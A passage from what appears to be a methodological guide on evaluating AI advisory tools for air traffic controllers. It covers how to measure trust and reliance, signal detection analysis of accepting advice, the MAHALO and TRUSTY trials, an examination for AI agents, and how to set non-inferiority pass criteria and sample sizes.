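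Bonelli reports better vigilance and situation awareness, less stress and fatigue, and fewer conflicts at peak traffic. Mental workload did not change significantly, which he attributes to unfamiliarity with the system and the need to monitor the AI's flights. The number of flights handled did not measurably increase either. However, CODA lists workload among the improvements in its announcement of the final results. Bonelli's account is probably more reliable because it is more cautious and gives reasons.

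The baseline makes the improvements hard to interpret. CODA's *Exploratory Research Plan (ERP)* (2024) took its reference runs from the earlier exercise instead of repeating them in March. If the same controllers returned, as the individual calibration suggests, they had more practice when they used CODA. If not, the comparison also includes differences between individuals. One of the three final scenarios had two traffic peaks, but none of the nine traffic samples planned for the earlier exercise did.

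The comparison is also complicated by the use of a person to play the AI. One controller worked the sector alone in the reference runs, but in the final trial a second controller played the AI and took over some of the flights. A second controller would be expected to reduce conflicts at peak traffic, whether or not mental state was measured. The plan's safety variable was the number of mid-air collisions, which would almost certainly have been zero in both conditions, so the conflict count is at least more informative.

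Physiological measures need extra care when they also trigger the support. If the system steps in when measured stress is unusually high, the next readings will tend to be lower even without help, because extreme values seldom last. A fair comparison would give other controllers the same help at the same times, regardless of their mental state. Any advantage of the adaptive version would then come from responding to the controller's condition. The project also combined physiological indices, questionnaire answers and simulator records into one index of how well controller and AI work together. Such an index can stay level while stress falls and errors rise, so the separate results matter more.

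Four controllers are too few to establish most of these effects. If CODA made no difference and each controller were equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would improve by chance in 0.5⁴ = 6.25% of trials, so even a unanimous result would miss the usual 5% threshold on this simple test. A standard test of averages would reach that threshold only if the average change were at least about 1.6 times the standard deviation of the individual changes. With so few controllers, the lack of a significant change in workload is also weak evidence that workload stayed the same.

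CODA planned to count agreement by 60% of controllers as success on its questionnaires, which means three out of four. If each controller agreed or disagreed at random, at least three would agree with a given statement 31% of the time. According to the plan, four people are too few for statistical significance but enough to judge whether such an early concept is viable.

It is reasonable to use four controllers to find out whether the headset works during an hour at a radar screen, whether controllers understand why the system proposes to take a flight, and which parts of the display get in the way. One clear problem reported by a single controller can be enough reason to change a display. Bonelli reports that the four controllers found the allocation of flights logical and that the interface still needs improvement.

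## Measuring trust and reliance

An aid helps when controllers accept its good advice and reject its bad advice, and too much trust can prevent this as easily as too little. Suppose controllers try two versions of a conflict adviser that are wrong equally often, and give one a trust score of 60 out of 100 and the other 80. If they accept more of the wrong advice from the version they trust more, its higher score is a warning, though the developer will probably prefer that version if trust scores are the only measure.

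Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire, but they have to measure reliance from behaviour because it is what controllers do with the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes trust as a broad impression of a system and reliance as varying from case to case. Either can occur without the other. For example, a controller with four conflicts to resolve and little time may accept a heading from an aid they distrust because working out a better one would take too long.

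### What trust questionnaires cover

One general trust scale, used in many fields, has twelve statements, such as "The system is reliable", which people typically rate from 1 to 7. Five of the statements express distrust, so researchers reverse those answers before averaging all twelve. *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)* describes an experiment with a tool for judging weather hazards in aviation. Average scores were 4.02 for the baseline version, 4.57 for a moderately accurate one and 4.58 for a highly accurate one, so the scale distinguished the two better versions from the baseline but hardly from each other. It could also fail to distinguish two fairly good conflict advisers in a trial.

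Shorter and more specific scales exist. In 2025, McGrath and colleagues tested the twelve statements on current AI applications and developed a three-statement version, according to *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of questionnaires about the use of AI. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* describes a nine-item scale about how well people understand a system and how well it performs. It also describes paired questions about trust in the system and confidence in one's own ability, based on the idea that operators use a system when they trust it more than themselves. Self-confidence is important to measure in controllers because someone with twenty years' experience may trust an aid a good deal and still prefer their own solution.

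EUROCONTROL commissioned the SHAPE Automation Trust Index (SATI), a questionnaire for air traffic simulations. According to *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* (Goillau, Kelly and colleagues, 2003), controllers mark their overall trust in the system on a line from 0 to 100% before the day's first run and again after the last. After the last run, they also rate the tool on seven scales, including its accuracy, how well they understand it and how much faith they have in it in unknown situations. They also rate their trust in colleagues, pilots, the simulated system and themselves.

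Goillau and colleagues tried early versions of their trust measure on four controllers and then on twenty, and the twenty objected to the word "trust". They felt that a controller either trusts a tool and uses it or does neither, and that a trust level of 57% meant nothing. In a follow-up questionnaire, 78% agreed that they either trusted automation or did not, and 78% said they had varying degrees of confidence in it. The team therefore drafted a version with a yes-or-no question about trust and a percentage scale for confidence, but had not tested it when they published. They also warn that some languages have only one word for both trust and confidence, as French may with *confiance*.

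| Questionnaire | Content | Suitable moment | Evidence about behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Twelve-item general scale | Trust and distrust of one system | After a block of runs | Scores respond to changes in how trustworthy the system is |
| Three-item short form | Trust in one system | Between runs | Scores predict the intention to rely |
| Paired trust and self-confidence | The aid compared with oneself | Between runs | Meant to predict who does the task, the person or the aid |
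| SATI | Overall trust, qualities of the tool, trust in other people | Start and end of the day | No check against behaviour in the 2003 guidelines |

Controllers should rate their trust in each tool separately, because otherwise they tend to rate the whole system by the part they trust least. In the simulation with twenty controllers, technical faults in the preceding week had already lowered trust in the whole system. A low score then may be weak evidence about the aid.

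Despite EUROCONTROL's questionnaire, *Adapting a Human–Automation Trust Scale to an Air Traffic Management Environment* (2014) still found no validated standard for measuring trust in air traffic management. It aimed to adapt the twelve-item scale for controllers.

### How well trust scores predict behaviour

Evidence is mixed on whether people's reported trust matches their behaviour. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites one study that found a strong relationship between the two and others that found large gaps. Wiegmann and colleagues, for example, found that people's estimates of an aid's reliability did not match how they used it. Schmitt and colleagues gave people a chatbot to help them answer comprehension questions, and found a large difference between what people said and what they did, which they called the "trust reliance paradox".

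The three-item scale that McGrath and colleagues developed predicts whether people intend to rely on an AI system, which is weaker evidence than a record of what they later do. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students who thought aloud and gave interviews expressed low trust in AI, citing its invented facts and weak mathematics, yet relied on it heavily. Social barriers kept them from relying on human experts, whom they trusted more. Students choosing whom to ask face a very different task from controllers separating aircraft, so the study supports measuring both trust and reliance but doesn't indicate how much they will differ in a control room.

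Controllers can decline to use a tool for reasons unrelated to trust. In the EUROCONTROL simulation, some ignored the conflict detector because they thought it unreliable, and others because it didn't help them. Counting how often controllers opened its window would not have distinguished the two groups. Goillau and colleagues wanted to compare trust scores with objective data such as traffic throughput or tool use, but one simulation had too few controllers and the other too many technical faults.

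A single score also hides differences between situations. Suppose an aid is right 95% of the time in calm weather and 60% of the time around thunderstorms. Trust of 80 out of 100 is too low for calm weather and too high for storms. Organisers can ask a more concrete question about each situation, "Of ten suggestions like this, how many would you expect to be right?", and compare the answers with the aid's actual record. If a controller answers eight for both situations even after several hours with the aid, they have not learned when to doubt it.

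Simulators make trust harder to measure because a failed aid endangers nobody. Goillau and colleagues suspect that controllers may make allowances for a tool in a simulation that they would not make with real aircraft, although one researcher they consulted had seen no difference in how British military controllers worked in the two settings. SESAR's *Explainability and Trust* concludes from simulations with expert controllers in the European project TAPAS that trust develops mainly during certification and training and is very easy to lose. A trust score after two days in a simulator may therefore differ a good deal from one after a year in service.

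The controllers at EUROCONTROL said they would go on trusting a conflict detector that missed a complicated conflict, but not one that missed a simple head-on conflict. If the organisers measure trust after deliberately introducing an error, the result will depend partly on which error they chose.

*Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) reports preliminary findings from controllers who watched two types of AI agent handle simulated traffic. The controllers found it somewhat helpful to see how the agents reached their decisions. Their trust also depended on whether they could make sense of the agents in a live operational context and judged their actions professionally competent. That seems a sound basis for trust, but watching an agent is different from having to accept or reject its advice.

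### Recording what controllers do with advice

Software can record most of the behaviour needed to measure reliance. Each measure has an innocent explanation that the organisers need to rule out:

| Measure | Definition | What can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acceptance | Share of advisories that the controller carries out as given | The controller had already planned the same thing |
| Override | Share that the controller changes or rejects | A turn of 20 degrees instead of 15 counts like a refusal |
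| Time to decide | Seconds from the advisory appearing to the response | A fast answer can mean blind trust or an easy case |
| Checking | Share of advisories for which the controller looks up the relevant data first | Looking at data is not the same as taking it in |
| Change of mind | Share of disagreements in which the controller drops their own first choice | The researchers must know the first choice |

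Advisories that expire without an answer need a category of their own, because a busy controller may never have seen them.

High acceptance can occur with almost no reliance. Imagine 100 conflicts in which a controller first states a solution and then sees the aid's advice. To keep the example simple, each solution is either right or wrong, and the two solutions are identical whenever both are right or both are wrong:

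| | Advice right | Advice wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Controller's first choice right | 70 | 15 |
| Controller's first choice wrong | 10 | 5 |

Suppose a controller receives advice in 100 cases, and in 75 of them it matches what the controller already planned to do. In the other 25, the advice is right in 10 cases and wrong in 15, and the controller switches to it in six of the 10 and three of the 15. The acceptance rate is then 75 + 6 + 3 = 84%, which could be mistaken for heavy use of the aid, but the advice changes only nine decisions. The controller is right in 85 cases before seeing the advice and 88 afterwards, a net gain of three correct decisions.

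The informative cases are those in which the controller's first choice differs from the aid's advice. To capture these cases, *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of people who watch for cyberattacks on drones, recorded decisions before and after the advice. One of its measures, relative positive AI reliance, is how often people switched to the advice when their first choice was wrong and the advice was right. In the example, the controller switched in 6 of 10 such cases, or 60%. The other, relative positive self-reliance, is how often people kept their first choice when it was right and the advice was wrong. The controller did so in 12 of 15 cases, or 80%. If a new display raises the first percentage and lowers the second, controllers are following the aid more without judging it any better.

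Asking controllers for their own choice before they see the advice takes time, and they may then defend that choice. This method works best with short recorded situations. In a full simulation, organisers can estimate the effect of the advice by comparing runs with the aid to baseline runs without it. If controllers choose a solution in 60% of baseline runs and in 85% of runs where the aid recommends it, the advice accounts for about 25 percentage points of that 85%.

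Controllers can also depend on an aid completely without accepting any advisory, if they stop scanning for conflicts because it shows no warnings. Research on baggage screening measures responses to alarms and to their absence separately. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* calculates "compliance" as the share of the aid's alarms in which the screener also reports a forbidden object, and "reliance" as the share of bags without an alarm that the screener lets through. Both measures include cases in which the screener would have made the same decision alone. An air traffic trial can measure reliance only if it contains conflicts that the aid misses.

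Asking people to report their own behaviour is an easier substitute for observing it. *Beyond AI Literacy* describes a questionnaire by Hou and colleagues that distinguishes reflective, cautious, thoughtless and collaborative use of generative AI, which comes closer to measuring reliance than a general trust score does. But people who accept advice thoughtlessly may be the least likely to notice that they do.

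### Two controllers with the same number of correct decisions

Suppose an aid gives two controllers the same 40 advisories, 30 of them right and 10 wrong. A decision is correct if the controller accepts a right advisory or rejects a wrong one.

| | Controller A | Controller B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right advisories accepted | 28 of 30 (93%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Wrong advisories accepted | 6 of 10 (60%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
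| All advisories accepted | 34 of 40 (85%) | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| Correct decisions | 28 + 4 = 32 | 24 + 8 = 32 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.25 | 1.68 |
| Response bias, c | −0.88 | 0 |

A looks like the better user of the aid when judged by acceptance, but the two made the same number of correct decisions. Someone who accepted all 40 without reading them would be correct 30 times, so neither total is impressive.

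Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, separates sensitivity from response bias, which these totals mix. It assumes that each advisory gives the controller an impression of how good it is, and that the controller accepts any advisory that looks better than a personal threshold. Right advisories look better on average, but some wrong ones look good too. Sensitivity is how well the controller can tell right advisories from wrong ones, measured as the distance between their average impressions in standard deviations. Response bias is the position of the threshold, which is negative if the controller accepts readily and positive if the controller tends to reject.

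If H is the share of right advisories accepted and F the share of wrong ones accepted, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2,

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve. For A, d′ is 1.50 − 0.25 = 1.25. For B it is 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68. B is better at distinguishing good advice from bad and has no leaning towards accepting or rejecting, while A accepts most of what appears. Telling A to be stricter would not make A as good as B. With a neutral threshold and the same sensitivity, A would accept about 22 of the right advisories and 2.7 of the wrong ones, which is worse than B on both counts. To catch up, A needs better information or practice in recognising bad advice.

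Higher sensitivity does not necessarily mean better performance, because the two kinds of error do different amounts of harm. A rejected 2 right advisories and accepted 6 wrong ones, while B rejected 6 right ones and accepted 2 wrong ones. Suppose rejecting a right advisory does 1 unit of harm and accepting a wrong one does k units. The total harm is then 2 + 6k for A and 6 + 2k for B. If wrong advisories create new conflicts and k is 10, the totals are 62 for A and 26 for B. If they only add a mile to a flight, while each needless rejection takes up a minute of a controller's time at the busiest part of the day, k might be 0.25. A then does better, with 3.5 against B's 6.5.

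The costs also determine where the threshold should be. With three right advisories for every wrong one, the best position is

c = ln(k / 3) / d′.

If both errors are equally serious, this gives −0.88 for A, which is exactly A's threshold. B's neutral threshold would be ideal if accepting a wrong advisory were three times as serious as rejecting a right one. If the errors are equally serious, B is too cautious and could make about 34 correct decisions instead of 32 by accepting more readily. The organisers and operational experts should therefore agree on how serious each error is before anyone calls a controller too trusting or too sceptical. They may have to do this for each advisory, since one missed head-on conflict matters more than several long detours.

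Ten wrong advisories are too few for firm conclusions about one person. The difference in sensitivity is 0.43, with a standard error of about 0.75, so it could easily be chance. The difference in bias is clearer, at 0.88 with a standard error of about 0.37. The formulas fail when a controller accepts all or none of one kind of advisory, because z is then infinite. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of advisories.

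### MAHALO and the preference for familiar advice

The MAHALO experiment compared personal, group and optimised advice, and also tested whether it helps to show controllers the reasoning behind the advice. Publications report different numbers of operational controllers. Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023) give both 35 and 36 in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*. Westin and colleagues count 34 and analyse 32 of them, 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden.

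Each controller supervised an automated agent in eighteen runs, with one conflict and one suggested heading per run. The suggestion appeared as a simple line, with a diagram of safe and unsafe headings, or with the diagram and text giving the intended distance between the aircraft. Controllers could accept the heading, alter it slightly, reverse the turn or change the altitude instead. Only the Swedish group could reject the advice outright.

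The clearest measure is how far controllers moved the aircraft from the separation that the advice aimed for. In one of the two traffic scenarios, the averages were:

| | Own style | Group style | Optimised | Separation targeted by optimised advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Italy | 1.62 miles | 1.52 miles | 0.54 miles | 6.6 miles |
| Sweden | 0.70 miles | 1.45 miles | 2.02 miles | 10.7 miles |

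The contrast probably has more to do with the advice than with the countries, because the project configured the optimising software differently for the two sites. In Italy, the software proposed small, early turns that left little more than the required 5 miles of separation. In Sweden, it proposed later turns that left about twice the required separation, and controllers tended to reduce that distance.

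The personal advice was also not closely tailored to each controller. The researchers had too little data to train a model on each controller, so they built the personal versions by hand from patterns in six solutions to each conflict. With the simplest display, Italian controllers rated the optimised advice as *more* like their own solution than the personal advice was (p = 0.005), so in that scenario the experiment did not really compare familiar with unfamiliar advice.

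Westin and colleagues then split each group by how close a controller's usual separation was to the optimised target. Controllers who were closer to the target generally responded better. With the fullest display in the other Italian scenario, they typically left the advised separation unchanged, while the rest changed it by a median of 2.57 miles. There were 84 possible comparisons of this kind (seven measures, three displays and two scenarios at each site), of which about four would reach significance by chance. Eleven were significant, ten of them in the expected direction. This is evidence that controllers prefer familiar separation distances, though the measures overlap and the groups had only seven or nine members.

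More explanation did not increase acceptance overall, and tended to reduce it among controllers whose preferences differed from the advice. Westin and colleagues sensibly interpret this to mean that controllers who could see the intended separation could also see that it wasn't the one they wanted. A good explanation should reduce acceptance when the advice is poor.

The preference for familiar advice has some justification, but it may not be good calibration. Controllers can check a familiar solution quickly and know how it usually turns out, which helps when time is short. Their habits may also reflect things the software ignores, such as how promptly pilots turn. However, resemblance to one's own solution is poor evidence that advice is right. Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues report in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (2023) that controllers rejected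 some valid solutions simply because they did not fit their own strategy. The paper draws on MAHALO and on ARTIMATION, the project tested at ENAC.

An aid that imitates the controller also can't offer a second opinion. Suppose a controller's first choice is wrong in 10% of conflicts. A perfect imitation recommends the same wrong solution each time, and the controller will accept it. An independent aid that is also wrong 10% of the time would share the controller's error in about 1% of conflicts. In the other 9% where the controller is wrong, the aid would disagree, which gives the controller a reason to look again.

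The MAHALO researchers report no deliberately wrong advisories, so their results cannot show whether controllers would have caught bad advice. In *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, Cocchioni and colleagues give as one of the project's conclusions that transparency is not required as long as the system is doing the right thing. The missing evidence weakens this conclusion, because the controller is there partly to notice when the system is wrong. Cocchioni and colleagues also warn that imitating individual controllers could make the whole system less efficient, and they recommend testing personalised advice against performance targets.

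A follow-up could vary familiarity and correctness separately. With invented acceptance rates, the result might be:

| | Right | Wrong | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar advice | 95% | 70% | 1.1 | −1.1 |
| Unfamiliar advice | 65% | 20% | 1.2 | 0.2 |

Here familiarity makes controllers accept more advice, right or wrong, and hardly affects their ability to tell the two apart. A trial that measured only the acceptance of right advice would record the rise from 65% to 95% as an improvement. MUFASA replayed controllers' own solutions to them, and its advice was always safe, so it also could not measure whether they would reject wrong advice.

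### The TRUSTY trial

In March 2025, 17 expert controllers took part in a trial at ENAC for TRUSTY, a European project on trust in AI for remote towers, where controllers watch an airfield through cameras. Each controller handled two airfields, according to ENAC's *Final Validation Experiment of the TRUSTY Project* (2025). At Toulouse-Blagnac, they directed aircraft by radio. At the small aerodrome of Muret-Lherm, they only supervised, without talking to pilots, while an AI aid reported events it had detected in video and sound. This setup is promising for studying reliance because Toulouse gave the controllers competing work, which a test of complacency needs.

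ENAC states that the trial was meant to study how people interact with AI, not to measure controllers' performance. This limits what a trust score from the trial could mean, because the seventeen controllers' trust in the aid would be well calibrated only if most of its reports were correct and the controllers noticed the incorrect ones.

ENAC promised results soon, but neither its announcement nor the project summary on CORDIS contains figures on trust or reliance. CORDIS's *Project Results* lists a validation report and a 2026 conference paper by Kebir, Veyrié and colleagues. The full validation report would help in assessing trust and reliance if it gives the number of false and missed detections and describes what controllers did about each.

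The project also aims to measure trust without asking controllers about it. CORDIS describes software that estimates workload, stress, vigilance and acceptance from brain activity and skin conductance, and feeds these estimates into a model of trust. Later versions are supposed to adjust the display and its explanations in real time. The technology is at an early stage, and researchers will need to check the model against controllers' behaviour as well as questionnaires. If the software adds explanation whenever measured trust falls, a controller who rightly doubts a false report of a vehicle on the runway may be persuaded to believe it. Tests should therefore include false reports with convincing explanations.

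## Setting the pass criterion, the number of controllers and the analysis

Besides choosing measures, the organisers have to decide what result counts as a pass, how many controllers they need and how they will analyse the data, and they have to write these decisions down before the first run. Suppose controllers resolve conflicts 12 seconds later with the aid than without it. A team that sets the pass criterion after seeing this figure can easily persuade itself that any delay under 15 seconds is harmless.

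### Why "no significant difference" is not a pass

Nuclear evaluators presume that performance is unacceptable until tests show otherwise. O'Hara and Wachtel explain that this presumption is necessary because a small trial with noisy data rarely produces clear evidence of anything. If evaluators presumed that a design was acceptable and looked for evidence against it, such a trial would favour approval, whereas under the nuclear presumption it leaves the design unapproved.

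The usual significance test presumes that the aid makes no difference. Suppose the aid actually slows controllers down, and the average slowdown is half the standard deviation of the individual slowdowns (each controller's response time with the aid minus their time without it). A trial with seven controllers has only about a 20% chance of finding this slowdown significant at the 5% level. The other 80% of such trials end with "no significant difference", which many readers will take to mean that the aid is safe.

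In Braunschweig, single controllers with the tools missed more exit altitudes in light traffic than pairs without them, but with five runs against three the difference was not significant. From the exit altitudes and the response times to workload prompts, Hunger and colleagues conclude that working alone with the tools hardly impairs situation awareness. Their abstract also reports no negative influence on safety or workload. The data are consistent with that conclusion, but also with a considerable deterioration.

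### Four sources of criteria

O'Hara and Wachtel list four places from which evaluators can take a pass criterion:

| Source | Nuclear example | Possible criterion for a conflict adviser |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engineering requirement | The crew completes a critical action within the time that the safety analysis allows | Controllers resolve every conflict at least two minutes before the predicted infringement |
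| Benchmark system | Workload is no higher than at an existing plant with a good record | Controllers resolve conflicts at most 15 seconds later than with today's system |
| Norms | Workload lies within the range found acceptable in many earlier evaluations | The same, with scores from earlier air traffic trials |
| Expert judgment | Specialists set the standard for diagnosing a fault | Instructors rate the controlling as satisfactory |

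An engineering requirement is the easiest pass criterion to defend, but few exist for workload or situation awareness. Norms take years to build. The aerospace industry has them for the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire because its engineers have used it in many evaluations, and O'Hara and colleagues think the nuclear industry as a whole should build them for its plants.

Benchmarks are more controversial. In a paper in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Human Factors Validation of Nuclear Power Plant Control Room Designs and Modifications* (2017), Notte rejects them for most new or modernised control rooms. Operators lose time walking along large panels in an old control room and searching for the right screen in a computerised one, so equal times could hide quite different problems. This objection is fair when everything changes at once, as it did in Braunschweig. It is weaker for an aid that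 adds advisories to a familiar radar screen, where today's system is a sensible benchmark.

In a talk in the same NEA proceedings, O'Hara reports that evaluators often struggle to set criteria for mental states and opinions, and to decide how large a difference from a benchmark should worry them.

### Judging AI agents by the standard for trainees

Expert judgment is the hardest criterion to fix in advance. The British examination for AI agents, which NATS developed with the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, is a useful attempt to do so. It is based on a five-month trainee course whose content follows legal requirements. In 15 workshops, controllers and instructors helped Carvell and colleagues select the training objectives that suit an agent. Developers may use about 30 practice exercises as often as they like.

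For each of the three hidden exercises, an instructor writes a report and grades every competency on a four-point scale, from "fully achieved" to "not achieved". A certified assessor then reads the three reports together and marks each competency as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. The team fixed this procedure in advance but did not set a pass mark. A small, isolated error will probably not fail a candidate, but a repeated flaw in technique may. A candidate with even one unsatisfactory competency fails the whole examination.

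Such a procedure works only if instructors grade alike. To check this, at least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 half-hour runs, some by trainees and some by agents. The average rank correlation between instructors was 0.59, where 1 means identical rankings. Carvell and colleagues call this agreement strong. It was far better than chance and no worse for agents than for trainees, but at 0.59 one strict or lenient instructor could still change a result.

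The team examined two prototypes. Hawk follows rules drawn from interviews with experts, and Falcon uses an evolutionary algorithm to search for efficient flight paths, so neither is a learned model.

| Agent and date | Satisfactory in | Unsatisfactory in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling and planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Nothing | All four competencies |
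| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning and coordination | Safety |

The safety grades show that experts can find problems that a count of separation infringements misses. The assessor noted that no aircraft lost separation under either agent, so both would have received full marks on such a count. But trainees learn to give instructions that keep aircraft apart even if a pilot responds late or the controller says nothing more. In Hawk's runs, the assessor found one unsafe instruction and six failures to ensure separation in this way.

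Hawk's improvement is harder to judge because its developers revised it after reading the assessor's comments, and the second round apparently used the same three exercises. Part of the gain may therefore be specific to that traffic. New exercises for each retest would remove the doubt. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes a plan to put another agent through the examination, but it lists interpretability as a competency where Carvell and colleagues list controlling. Results for the two sets of agents will be comparable only if the competencies are the same.

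An aid in use needs a different assessment because a controller decides whether to follow its advice. Hawk's seven faulty instructions would do no harm as advisories if controllers rejected them all. An agent with perfect grades could still make a sector less safe if controllers stopped looking for conflicts themselves. The trainee standard is also too low for this purpose, because licensed controllers should meet it without any aid, which leaves little room for the grades to improve.

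Organisers can still use the method. Instructors who don't know which runs used the aid could grade recordings of the same controllers working with and without it, and note each case where a controller kept aircraft apart but didn't ensure that they would stay apart. The criterion might be that the aid adds no more than one such case per ten runs. Developers can rerun an agent as often as they like, but this comparison needs real controllers, and the organisers have to work out how many.

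### Non-inferiority and the choice of margin

This is a non-inferiority criterion, which requires evidence that the treatment is not worse than the baseline by more than a margin fixed in advance. Let d be the true average deficit with the aid, such as how many seconds it slows controllers down, and let M be the margin. The starting assumption is that d is at least M. The aid passes if the upper end of a 90% confidence interval for d is below M, so an aid that is worse by M or more has at most a 5% chance of passing.

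With a margin of 1.5 seconds, four invented trials might turn out like this:

| Average slowdown | 90% confidence interval | Ordinary significance test | Non-inferiority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 seconds | −0.8 to 1.2 | No significant difference | Pass |
| 0.2 seconds | −2.3 to 2.7 | No significant difference | Not shown |
| 0.6 seconds | 0.2 to 1.0 | Significantly slower | Pass |
| 2.4 seconds | 1.7 to 3.1 | Significantly slower | Fail |

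The first two trials have the same average and the same result in an ordinary significance test, yet only the first supports using the aid. In the third, the aid is certainly slower but still passes, because the delay is at most a second, which is too short to matter operationally by the organisers' standard. Statistical significance depends heavily on the size of the trial, and with enough controllers even a delay of a tenth of a second would be significant.

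The margin should be based on operational needs. If controllers now resolve conflicts four minutes ahead on average, experts can ask how controllers use that time. Two minutes may be enough to try a second solution when a pilot does not respond. Losing 15 seconds might then be tolerable, but losing 90 would leave too little time for the conflicts that controllers notice late.

Another approach, used in drug trials, is to preserve most of the benefit of the existing treatment. In heavy traffic in Braunschweig, a pair of controllers prevented an average of 17 of the 27 missed exit altitudes that occurred with nobody in control. A provider that insisted on keeping 90% of this benefit would accept at most 1.7 additional misses per run. The choice of 90% is still a judgment, but operational staff can at least debate it.

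The organisers should choose the margin in seconds or misses and convert it to standard deviations afterwards. A margin set only in standard deviations, such as half of one, allows a longer delay in a noisy simulator, where the standard deviation is larger. The organisers should be even more suspicious of a margin that happens to require only as many controllers as are available.

Two other problems are specific to non-inferiority trials. The first is that if the traffic is so light that everyone does well, a poor aid will look as good as the baseline. The trial needs evidence that its measures can detect a difference. In Braunschweig, doubling the traffic did not change response times to workload prompts, so similar response times in two conditions would be weak evidence of similar workload. The second problem is gradual decline. If a provider replaces its system four times and each version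 is one second slower than the last, every version may pass with a margin of 1.5 seconds against its predecessor, although the final version is four seconds slower than the original. Comparing every version with the original system prevents this.

Showing non-inferiority is enough only if the aid has some other benefit, such as lower cost. A developer who advertises an aid as safer has to show that it improves safety.

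### How many controllers

In the crossover design described earlier, each controller works with and without the aid. If the aid is truly as good as the baseline, the approximate number of controllers is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² / (M / s)²,

where s is the standard deviation of the paired differences. The 1.645 corresponds to a 5% risk of passing an aid whose deficit equals the margin, and the 0.842 to an 80% chance (the power) of passing one that is as good as the baseline. For a margin of half a standard deviation, n is 6.18 / 0.25 = 24.7, or 25 controllers. Because the organisers must estimate s from the same small sample, the exact number is slightly higher:

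| Margin in standard deviations | Controllers, simple formula | With small-sample correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7 | 8 |
| 0.75 | 11 | 13 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 27 |
| 0.25 | 99 | 101 |

A trial with seven controllers, as in Braunschweig, can therefore rule out only a deficit of about one standard deviation or more (0.94 by the simple formula, 1.07 with the correction). If a controller's response times vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 seconds, the differences between two runs have a standard deviation of 2 × √2 ≈ 2.8 seconds. A trial with seven controllers could then rule out a slowdown of about 3 seconds or more, compared with 2.2 seconds for twelve controllers and 1.4 seconds for 27.

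These figures assume that the aid makes no difference. For a margin of 0.5, the number of controllers needed rises from 25 to 39 if the aid is worse by 0.1 standard deviations, and falls to 13 if it is better by 0.2.

The organisers have to guess s before the trial, and O'Hara and colleagues suggest using a pilot study. But a pilot with six people gives only a rough estimate. If their differences have a standard deviation of 2.8 seconds, the true value could plausibly lie between 1.8 and 6.9 seconds. It is safer to plan with a value above the estimate and to look for data from earlier trials in the same simulator.

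Doing more runs per controller reduces the number of controllers needed, but only to a limit. Suppose the aid's effect varies between controllers with a standard deviation of 2 seconds, in addition to the standard deviation of 2 seconds between runs. Then s² is 4 + 8 = 12 with one run per condition, 4 + 4 = 8 with two, and 4 + 2 = 6 with four. For a margin of 1.73 seconds, the required number of controllers falls from 25 to 17 and then to 13. More runs cannot bring it below nine, because they do not reduce the differences between controllers.

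Many providers will not be able to release 27 controllers. They can accept a wider margin if operational experts agree to it, share a trial with other providers, or call the trial exploratory. Nuclear plants have the same difficulty. Lau, in another paper in the NEA proceedings, points out that equivalence tests typically need more data than tests for a difference, and that plants can seldom spare enough crews even to test for a difference.

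### Why 308 answers are not 308 controllers

The controller is the unit of analysis, even though a trial with seven controllers can easily produce thousands of data points. If one of the seven dislikes the workload prompt and always answers late, repeating the prompt every three minutes records the same habit again, and the sample size is still seven. Where people work as a crew, the crew is the unit, because its members affect each other's results.

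Hunger and colleagues tested the 308 responses to the workload prompts as if they were all independent. By that test, controllers answered significantly faster with the tools, by 1.74 seconds (standard error about 0.68, p = 0.011).

If the analysis uses one average difference for each of the seven controllers, a difference of 1.74 seconds is significant only if the standard deviation of those seven values is below about 1.9 seconds. The published figures suggest that chance variation between single answers would by itself produce a standard deviation of about 1.8 seconds, if each controller gave some 19 answers in the baseline and 25 with the tools. This rough estimate is probably a little high, since the published variation includes lasting differences between people. Even so, for the standard deviation to stay below about 1.9 seconds, the tools would have to help all the controllers by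 nearly the same amount, and they almost certainly helped some more than others.

A mixed model makes these sources of variation explicit. For each response time it has the form

y = m + t + u + v + r + e.

Here m is the overall average, t is the average effect of the tools, u is the controller's usual speed, and v is how much the tools' effect on this controller differs from the average effect. The term r covers anything specific to the run, such as a talkative partner, and e is the remaining variation in a single answer. A full analysis would add terms for traffic level, run order and team.

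Suppose v has a standard deviation of 2 seconds and r of 1 second. With seven controllers, 11 baseline runs and 14 treatment runs, the squared standard error of t is roughly

4/7 + (1/11 + 1/14) + 0.46 ≈ 1.19,

where 0.46 is the square of the original standard error. The new standard error is 1.1 seconds, and the same difference of 1.74 now gives p ≈ 0.16. Prompting the controllers every 30 seconds would produce six times as many answers, but it would shrink only the last term. The standard error would still be 0.9.

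These values for v and r are invented, and the real analysis might come out better or worse. With so few people, software also estimates the variances poorly. Averaging each controller's answers in each condition and testing the seven differences is simpler and loses little. The baseline controllers worked in pairs, which left only four separate teams, and neither method fully solves this problem.

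### Several measures and incomplete data

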